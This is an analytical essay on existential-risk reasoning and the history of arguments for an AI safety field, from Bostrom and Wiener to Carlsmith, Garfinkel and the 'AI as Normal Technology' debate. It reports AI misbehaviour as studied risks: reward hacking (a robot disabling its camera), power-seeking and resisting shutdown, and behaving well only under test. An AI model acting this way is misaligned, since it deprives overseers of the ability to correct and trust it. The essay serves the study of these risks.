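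In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some invention will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another.

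In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg retells Bostrom's thought experiment about how luck could have mattered with nuclear weapons. Making a bomb requires rare materials and expensive facilities, but before physicists understood chain reactions, they had no reason to be sure that household ingredients wouldn't work. If household ingredients had worked, a few angry people could have destroyed any city.

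Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that they work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. The dangerous inventions that Bostrom pictures as balls in an urn are therefore among the hardest to ban. Sandberg instead proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing vaccines and ways to detect germs before the tools that would make new germs easy to build. Safety researchers could do useful work of this kind even if a dangerous invention is inevitable.

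Torres adds that a dangerous tool also needs someone who would use it. Most states and terrorist groups want to change the world and survive in it, so few would knowingly end it, although many more people could do so by accident. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because a record of harmless inventions doesn't rule out a black ball later. The proposed remedy, a government able to watch everybody, might stop a lone bomber but could also become a permanent tyranny. Under Bostrom's own definition, that would be an existential catastrophe if it ruined humanity's prospects.

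### Two hundred billion dollars a year

Bostrom and six colleagues put the case to governments in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Oxford centre he directed. It covered synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), distributed manufacturing and artificial intelligence. According to the brief, five features set these technologies apart:

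- They could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people.
- They may be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because small states or private groups could use them.
- They may develop faster than politicians expect.
- There are no past frequencies from which to estimate the odds.
- People can't rely on trial and error to learn how to handle them.

The brief also explained why markets and governments would do too little. Everyone in the world benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe, so a country that pays to reduce it gets only a small part of the benefit. People tend to notice a danger after it has happened once, which would be too late for a global catastrophe. The costs of regulation fall on a few companies that can lobby against it, while the benefits are spread across many people and are invisible when the rules work. People not yet born have much to lose but can't vote.

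To show how much was at stake, the authors estimated the yearly cost of the risk in purely economic terms:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---:|
| World output stays at $70 trillion a year, and future output is discounted at 3% a year | $2,333 trillion (70 ÷ 0.03) |
| A catastrophe destroys one tenth of that value | $233 trillion |
| The chance is 10% a century, spread evenly, or 0.1% a year | $233 billion a year |

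The brief rounds this down to at least $200 billion. Raising the discount rate to 5% would lower the answer only to $140 billion. The 10% figure has much less support. It comes from a survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, who put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century at more than 10%. People who attend such a conference are likely to think the danger unusually high. If the true chance were 1%, the answer would be $23 billion, and nobody has data that could show whether 1% or 10% is closer to the truth.

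Beckstead and Ord, who helped write the brief, were more careful about a similar survey in the same year. Their *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014) warned against taking AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe at face value. The researchers were experts in building AI, not in forecasting its effects, past predictions about AI had a mixed record, the figures were only personal degrees of confidence, and just 29 of the 100 people asked had replied. Most of these objections also apply to the conference survey.

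Humans have survived natural disasters for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, so by the 3/*n* rule the chance of natural extinction is probably below about 1 in 670 per century. The same method doesn't work for engineered germs or advanced AI, which have no long record to draw on.

The $200 billion is also an expected loss, not the value of research. On the brief's assumptions, a research programme that lowered the risk by one hundredth would be worth about $2.3 billion a year.

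### When the safety argument is wrong

Sometimes scientists can calculate the odds of a catastrophe, and the answer is reassuringly small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure assumes the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

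Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and thinks that even if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is wrong then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate of the risk. The possibility that it is right adds about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

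A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic, given an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get. Errors can lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tonnes, because their model had left out what one form of lithium would contribute. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

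Ord and colleagues' main test case was particle colliders, machines that smash atomic particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might produce a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more strange matter. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

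A 1999 paper used this argument to estimate that the risk from a collider at Brookhaven was less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the paper calculated.

In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody on a destroyed planet would be around to ask the question. They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The gap therefore hadn't led anyone to overlook a real danger, but nobody knew that when the machine was switched on.

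For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists built a stronger safety case from three arguments. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If that was wrong too, dangerous black holes produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that have survived. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000. If they share an assumption, that chance can be higher.

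*Probing the Improbable* is most convincing about very small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind the Geneva analysis spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure on its own. The formula is much less useful for estimating the actual risk. In the worked example, the thousandfold increase comes entirely from the guess that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. If that guess were one in a billion, the total would stay at about one in a billion.

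Ord and colleagues wanted experts from outside physics to help assess the risk, which is a good reason for independent review. Yet no collider safety field followed, and it is hard to see what one would do. Although the imagined harm was as large and irreversible as harm can be, a small number of physicists could answer most of the question with existing theory and observations of stars. Catastrophic stakes justify careful checking, but a lasting field also needs questions that take more than a few good papers to answer.

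### Invented odds and contradictory caution

If any chance of a huge loss counts as a reason to act, someone can justify any demand by making up a large enough loss. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a huge reward. The stranger can always name a reward big enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts about the promise.

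Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They replied that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two imaginary risks cancel out. Beckstead and Ord ask for a "baseline of scientific plausibility" before a risk gets special treatment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that, for AI, the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This avoids Pascal's mugging, but a large probability can be as badly founded as a small one. A safer test is to require a physical mechanism and a study whose result could change the estimate. The feeding experiments on mirror nutrients meet that test.

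The strong form of the precautionary principle says that society should not take an action that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the principle forbids every option, because refusing a technology can also cause serious harm. For instance, closing nuclear reactors led Germany to burn more coal.

Geoengineering is a harder case because spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere might cause drought or damage the ozone layer, while not spraying them might allow catastrophic warming. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge note that doing nothing is also a decision. They add that once a country started spraying, it might not be able to stop safely, because the warming could return suddenly.

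Considering option value avoids Sunstein's trap because it means comparing both choices instead of condemning one. A pause in spraying is easier to reverse than a programme the climate has come to depend on, so a pause is better if research can produce useful findings in the meantime. If warming is about to pass a point of no return, the pause is also irreversible and loses this advantage.

### Choosing between problems

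Preventing even a plausible catastrophe competes with other causes for money. Many funders influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. In the 80,000 Hours version, scale is the good done per 1% of the problem solved, tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in effort, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

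Technology B has 1,000 expected deaths a year. If 10% more research would lower that risk by 1%, it would save 10 expected lives. When researchers already spend $10 million a year, that extra research costs $1 million, or $100,000 per life. When they already spend $1 billion, another $1 million is only 0.1% more and saves a tenth of an expected life, which works out to $10 million per life.

The test is useful because a high score for scale can't make up for zero tractability. As the researcher Ben Garfinkel later argued about AI, a technology can be enormously important even if people today have little chance to change how it turns out. In practice, scale tends to dominate the result because estimates of what is at stake can differ by a factor of a trillion, while people seldom estimate tractability at less than one in a million. The test also measures the value of the next dollar, so a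 field that was a good investment with ten researchers may be a poor one with ten thousand.

### Thorstad's arithmetic

The largest estimates of scale count everyone who might ever live. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged this kind of calculation without disputing that future people matter.

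Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that Bostrom's figure refers to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The reduction that sounds tiny is therefore enormous, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

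Thorstad's next objection is that saving humanity from one danger does little good if another soon kills everyone. Under one model in a well-known study of biological risks, a $250 billion programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculated the cost with a total existential risk of 20% per century, and assumed that the programme would lower biological risk only in the present century. The cost per year of life rose to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. He also argues that the future population may be far smaller than the Earth could support, because birth rates are falling. In one projection, only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born.

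Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* concludes from the second point that if the risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth just a tenth of a century of human life. At that level of risk, humanity can expect only about four more centuries after this one.

The result changes if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and next, then 0.1% per century, so that a safe future would last about 999 centuries on average. The same cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. The chance of surviving the next is 80%, so the cut is worth about 16 centuries (0.02 × 0.8 × 999). If the danger lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth only 2.8 centuries. The huge estimates therefore depend on both a high risk now and a short period of danger followed by lasting safety.

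Thorstad finds little evidence for such a period. New technology created today's dangers, and later technology may create worse ones. Safety research can also add to the danger, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Others hope that richer societies will spend more on safety, but Thorstad replies that they may still spend too little, for much the same reasons the Oxford brief gave.

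A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *There's a typo in the title of this post*, objected that Thorstad's "mistakes" are disputable assumptions about risk and population, not errors in moral mathematics. That is fair, but the estimates Thorstad criticises also depend on assumptions, often unstated ones. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that the long-run risk may be much lower than pessimists think, which would make the future longer and any single avoidable catastrophe a greater loss.

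The simplest reply counts only the current population of 8 billion. If there really is a 20% chance of extinction this century, lowering it to 18% would save 160 million expected lives. Thorstad's argument weakens the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than anything else, but not the claim that it is worth doing. In *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert, he agreed that preventing pandemics is important whatever one thinks about future generations, though he suspects that preventing malaria may do more good. A government choosing between the two would still need evidence that the extinction risk is 20% and that its money could lower it to 18%.

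## The first arguments for an AI safety field, 1960–2022

Many of the people who put this century's existential risk at 15% to 20% think AI is the largest part of it. Their argument predates the machines it concerns. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from a draughts program that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat its programmer using tactics he had not foreseen.

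Wiener argued that machines work so fast that people may not understand what one is doing until it is too late to stop it. If a factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought that human understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance to prevent disasters. If nobody can intervene in time, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

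Wiener also saw a case in which trial and error would fail. Armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear missiles, but a machine could not learn this from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to practise on war games, and if the scoring rules were wrong, it might achieve a winning score while destroying its own country. Teller had reasoned in much the same way about reactors and chaired a committee that could send a design back, but Wiener did not propose an institution.

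The British statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Even so, his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine soon.

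### From an institute to a cleaning robot

The first organisation to work on the problem also began by trying to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for this purpose on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that such an AI might not share human values. The institute, known since 2013 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then turned most of its research to what is now called alignment.

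In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) set out the institute's case. They feared an indifferent AI more than a malicious one, because it might put the energy and materials people need to other uses. Such an AI might behave well until nobody could stop it, and might improve itself faster than researchers could develop safety measures. They thought a global ban would be hard to enforce because AI offered such large benefits, so they wanted research on AI that would keep good motives as it redesigned itself.

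Bostrom made the fullest case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. But he also argued that most goals would give an AI reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, since both would help it achieve its goal.

Two years later, six researchers, most of them at Google Brain and OpenAI, restated the worry as engineering. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

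- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own camera.
- Oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every item.
- Exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Changed surroundings: habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

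*Concrete Problems* gave machine-learning researchers something they could test straight away, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark paper. But its practical focus also made it harder to argue for a separate field. Amodei and colleagues admitted that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge, and a manufacturer's own engineers usually solve problems like small accidents with cleaning robots.

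### The argument in six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into premises that readers could check one by one. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The right-hand column adds the reason each premise gives for having a safety field.

| Premise | Probability | Reason supplied |
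|---|---:|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | None alone; it sets the timing |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | External harm, since developers profit while everyone bears the risk |
| 3. Building such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Failure of trial and error |
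| 4. Some of the AI in use seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Scale |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Irreversibility |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Scale and irreversibility |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called the original estimate highly unstable, and disagreements about the premises compound quickly. A reader who accepted his other figures but put premises 3, 4 and 5 at 10% each would get 1 in 2,000, while putting them at 80% each would give 25%.

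Premise 3 is the main reason research might be necessary. Developers of modern AI search automatically for a system that scores well, and often can't explain how the result works, whereas engineers design a bridge part by part from physics they understand. Testing may not make up for this, because a capable system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well during tests. Carlsmith cites a crude example from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test and resume outside it. When Ofria varied the test to disguise it, others evolved to replicate quickly only some of the time, so some still passed.

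Carlsmith took the commercial reasons for safety seriously. A cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell, and he put the direct cost of the 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion. But he worried mainly about AI that behaved well enough to be profitable while still having the wrong goals. If such AI could copy itself and resist correction, its failure would be more like a virus escaping than an aeroplane crashing, and developers could tolerate far fewer mistakes.

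Carlsmith deliberately left aside what anyone could do to lower the risk, so none of his six premises is about leverage. Even a sound argument for all six would show that there is a danger, but not that research could reduce it. The argument also doesn't depend on the AI being general. Carlsmith thought an AI skilled only at hacking could be very dangerous, while one skilled only at some branch of medical science would be much safer than a system that could do everything.

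### One flaw in many places

The argument from generality starts from economics. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; final version 1995) described technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, that drive growth across a whole economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau list Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria for a general-purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and cheaper, and makes it easier to invent other things.

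A flaw in a widely used technology spreads when users share the faulty component. Two factories may use quite different electric motors, so a flaw in one motor need not affect the other factory. Developers now train a "foundation model" once, on broad data, and other people adapt it to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares a fault in such a model to a defective part fitted in many cars or aeroplanes. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) points out that if the model has memorised someone's private data, every adapted version could leak it.

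Suppose 100 services each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about one fails on an average day, and ten or more fail together about once in 36,000 years. If all 100 run on one model that fails on 1% of days, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together about once every three months. A regulator who oversees only one sector would not notice the difference, and that is the best reason to have a group of researchers who study the shared model itself.

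Sharing a model also has advantages, since a repair to it can reach every user and adapted models may inherit its strengths as well as its faults. The evidence on faults is also less consistent than the car-part comparison suggests. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measured how often several systems all failed the same individual. Training the systems on the same data made this more common. When they shared a foundation model instead, the results were mixed and depended on how the developers had adapted it.

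Some people draw the opposite conclusion from AI's generality, that it should be made safe separately for each use, as most software is. If hospitals, banks and armies all use AI, its dangers will depend on what each does with it, and the people who know most about medical errors work in medicine. Amodei and colleagues considered this approach for side effects, with each designer handling them as part of a specific task. They preferred a general solution because a robot that paints walls and one that cleans floors should both avoid knocking over furniture. The disagreement is about where the flaws come from. Hospital staff can correct a badly chosen dose limit, but they can do little about a fault in the training method that every model shares.

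### How electricity became safer

Electricity had both kinds of flaw. In the 1880s companies strung high-voltage wires above the streets of New York, and several people died in well-publicised accidents. The city made the companies bury the wires, and much of its electricity was off around New Year 1890 while they did so. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, opposed burying the wires and wanted a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. A ban would have helped his business more than public safety, because both kinds of current were dangerous at high voltage.

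Insurers had a better reason to find out what worked, because they paid for the fires. New York's fire underwriters issued wiring standards in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that met them. British engineers published similar rules the next year. In 1897 insurers and professional societies agreed on an American electrical code, and in 1898 Underwriters Laboratories published its first list of approved devices, after testing products such as sockets and switches.

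Electric shocks and electrical fires happen the same way in a bakery and a hospital, so one wiring code could cover both. The makers and users of ovens or surgical lamps dealt with the dangers specific to that equipment. Underwriters Laboratories had permanent staff, methods and income, so it was close to being a safety research field, though it mostly tested products for hazards that engineers already understood.

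Generality is therefore a good reason to do the common part of safety work once, for everybody. The history of electricity gives less support for starting that work before any accident. A faulty switch usually burned down one building at a time, and the first few fires were enough warning for everyone else who had bought the same switch. The comparison holds for AI only if its flaws also cause small failures before they cause a large one.

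### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel (2018), a researcher who wanted the field to grow, offered some of the most careful criticism of it in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists in London. He began with what he called the "big deal" argument, which holds that the long-run future matters most, technology will change it greatly, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future.

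Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. Electricity and the steam engine changed the world, yet it's hard to name anything an individual could have done early on to improve their effects in a lasting and foreseeable way. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well would have had little idea how to benefit people living today. An individual has that kind of leverage only when the outcome is still open and will last once settled.

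The early wiring rules are a partial exception, since American electricians still work under a descendant of the 1897 code. But the insurers were trying to prevent fires in their own time, while Garfinkel was asking about effects that last for many generations. That is a much harder test, which few safety fields would pass.

He then looked at three ways in which AI might do lasting harm:

- **Instability.** Competition over AI could make war between great powers more likely, by changing which countries are strong or by making attack easier than defence. Garfinkel thought this plausible and badly under-researched. Still, nobody knew whether AI would be destabilising, and a medium-sized war might not alter the distant future.
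- **Lock-in.** A decision about AI might become permanent, as the design of the US Constitution has lasted for centuries. He found few examples of lock-in that long, apart from the major religions, and fewer where people could have predicted what would be good to lock in. He did not expect irreversible decisions about AI soon.
- **Accidents.** Safety failures might become so extreme that they derail civilisation. Garfinkel accepted the engineering problems in *Concrete Problems* but found the step from those to catastrophe poorly argued.

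In the standard story about accidents, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other, then pursues a simple goal it has been given, such as making paperclips, by seizing the world's resources. Garfinkel saw little reason to expect such a jump. The order of events also seemed wrong to him, because developers usually shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming more capable. And machine learning already handles tasks that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising a face, so he didn't see why human preferences should be uniquely difficult. Carlsmith's later version avoids some of these objections, since it doesn't need a sudden jump and concerns what an AI is motivated to do rather than what it understands.

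In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel also criticised the inference from "most possible designs are dangerous" to "we will probably build a dangerous one". Most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, but engineers do not choose designs at random. He thought that if AI improved gradually, people would probably see minor versions of each safety problem before the severe ones. That would make AI more like electricity, but Carlsmith's worry about systems that behave well under test is a reason to doubt that people would notice the small failures.

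Garfinkel's other concern was "justification drift", in which a community stays equally committed to AI while its reasons change. He compared it to a warning light on a car's dashboard and admitted that it applied to him. Concern about accidents had first drawn him to the subject, but by 2018 he was more concerned about instability. He had also spoken to researchers who were still quite concerned about catastrophic accidents but no longer based their arguments on a sudden jump. Carlsmith replied that he saw some drift, but that his core concern had stayed the same: advanced AI agents would be powerful, and the wrong goals could give them reasons to disempower people. People can also change their reasons honestly, if critics have exposed a weak one and a better one is available. It would be more reassuring if they said in advance which findings would make them give up the conclusion.

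Garfinkel still favoured more work on AI safety and governance. He said that no way of improving the far future was certain to succeed, and that AI at least offered plausible routes. His argument relied heavily on how neglected the field was. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on the technical or governance problems with very long-term effects in mind. In 2020 he continued to support expanding the field, but said he would not be comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending if the whole case rested on a few recent blog posts.

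### Was it too early?

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to advance through many small improvements spread across many firms, so that no single system would leap far ahead. Without such a leap, he argued, most safety work could wait until engineers had real systems with faults to fix.

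Even if a technology is far off, safety research may need to start before there is clear warning of its arrival. If researchers need 20 years to make it safe but get only eight years' warning, waiting for the warning means finishing 12 years late, whether the technology arrives in 2030 or 2100. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that nobody could rule out powerful AI within a few decades, and that with so much at stake it was best to allow for it. Garfinkel doubted much else in their case but agreed that distance was a poor reason to put off the work. He thought it would be hard to put the chance of major developments within 30 years below about 1%.

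Lead time helps only if the early work is useful, which is the harder half of the Collingridge dilemma. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that reducing the risk would become easier to study as advanced AI came closer, so they wanted to begin with work whose benefits would accumulate, such as research programmes that others could continue. MIRI's own technical research is a discouraging example. From 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on mathematical foundations, while most progress in AI came from training large neural networks. By 2020 MIRI's leaders doubted that their research would produce results in time. MIRI probably contributed more by bringing researchers from other backgrounds into the field than through its technical research.

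By late 2026, Carlsmith's first two premises look largely right, since companies are competing to sell AI that plans and carries out long tasks. The later premises are still in dispute. Ng's objection was wrong about how far off the problem was. Hanson's was partly right about how progress would happen, since no single system has suddenly leapt ahead, but gradual progress took much less time than many people had expected. MIRI, which was founded to bring smarter-than-human AI sooner, now wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment.

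## The dispute over whether AI is an ordinary technology, since 2023

MIRI wants to halt AI development, but the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI doesn't require such a drastic response. They explain why in "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Concern about an AI catastrophe had spread since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but Narayanan and Kapoor say the sceptics became an organised camp only in 2024, during a fight over a California AI safety bill.

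"AI as Normal Technology" calls even transformative technologies like electricity and the internet normal, because people shaped their effects over decades through companies, laws and habits. It predicts that AI will follow the same course and argues that people can stay in control of it without a scientific breakthrough.

### Why ordinary safeguards might be enough

Their argument starts from the gap between inventing a technology and using it. AI does harm or good when people use it, so the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of research, and adoption is slow. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

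AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

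Slow adoption gives organisations time to test. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it steals them or ignores traffic laws, the owner switches it off, and nobody puts it in charge of a factory. An AI that would wreck the world to make paperclips should therefore fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with major ones. This argument holds only if early behaviour predicts later behaviour, but Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave well in the test and badly outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have already shown some deception. They call this an engineering problem because developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to detect deception.

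They expect customers and regulators to punish careless companies. Among makers of driverless cars, the cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also list steamboats among the industries where firms neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Steamboats are an imperfect example, since explosions per mile were already falling before the 1852 law. They raise social media as a counterexample and expect some uses of AI to have the same problem. Social harms are so hard to trace to the algorithm that recommends posts that neither the market nor regulators did much about them.

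Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can stop people from misusing AI by training models to refuse harmful requests, because a model has no information about whether a persuasive email will be used for marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences "downstream" of the model, where an attack would be carried out. These defences include email filters, browser warnings and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. They expect the same defences to help if an AI system itself acts against people.

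### A risk that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment, in which advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, as a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path already determined whether it would hit, so the 2% reflected what the astronomers didn't know, and further observations showed that it would miss. By contrast, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, no observation made now can settle whether war will happen, because the events that will decide it haven't happened yet.

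The label is a better argument for research than for doing less about AI. Suppose a mission to deflect an asteroid costs $1 billion and a few more weeks of observation cost $1 million. If there is a 2% chance that the mission will prove necessary, observing first costs $21 million on average, including the observation. This works only if there is still time to launch after the observations, and while astronomers had a date for the possible impact, 2032, nobody has a comparable date for AI.

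The case for a lasting field rather than a single study is also stronger for AI than for the asteroid. Astronomers had to settle YR4's path only once because it didn't depend on anything people did. Whether an AI system has dangerous goals depends on how its developers trained it, and they keep training new ones. A finding that today's systems are safe may not hold for the next ones, so researchers have to keep checking.

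Narayanan and Kapoor want more research funding, better monitoring of how people use AI, and joint studies by researchers who disagree. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls threats to humanity's existence a valid worry and says he is glad people are studying them. But he and Kapoor object to restrictions based on such worries. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

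### The AI Futures Project's reply

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost every task within about two years. The group answers six of their theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks most of the limits they describe would then disappear.

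| Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis | The AI Futures Project's reply | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | The boldest users set the pace | Fact |
| The outside world limits how fast AI can improve | Future AI may need far less data to learn | Fact |
| AI won't far surpass people who use AI tools | Nothing fixes the limit at the human level | Fact, and partly definition |
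| People can control AI without aligning it | Only while AI is about as capable as people | Fact |
| Catastrophic misalignment is merely speculative | Uncertainty is no reason to assume safety | How to act |
| What comes after the next few decades can wait | Our children will need us to have prepared | How to act |

The two sides disagree about how fast people are adopting AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 with a guide to their view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They point to another survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Adoption looks faster when measured by how many people use AI at all than by what they trust it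 to do.

Averages of this kind matter less to the AI Futures Project's scenario, which requires fast adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. As evidence that companies skip the careful testing in minor tasks, the project cites a chatbot on the social network X that called itself "MechaHitler" after an update.

As an example of the limits to progress, Narayanan and Kapoor note that driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It attributes the delay to current AI's need for large amounts of data, which it thinks could change.

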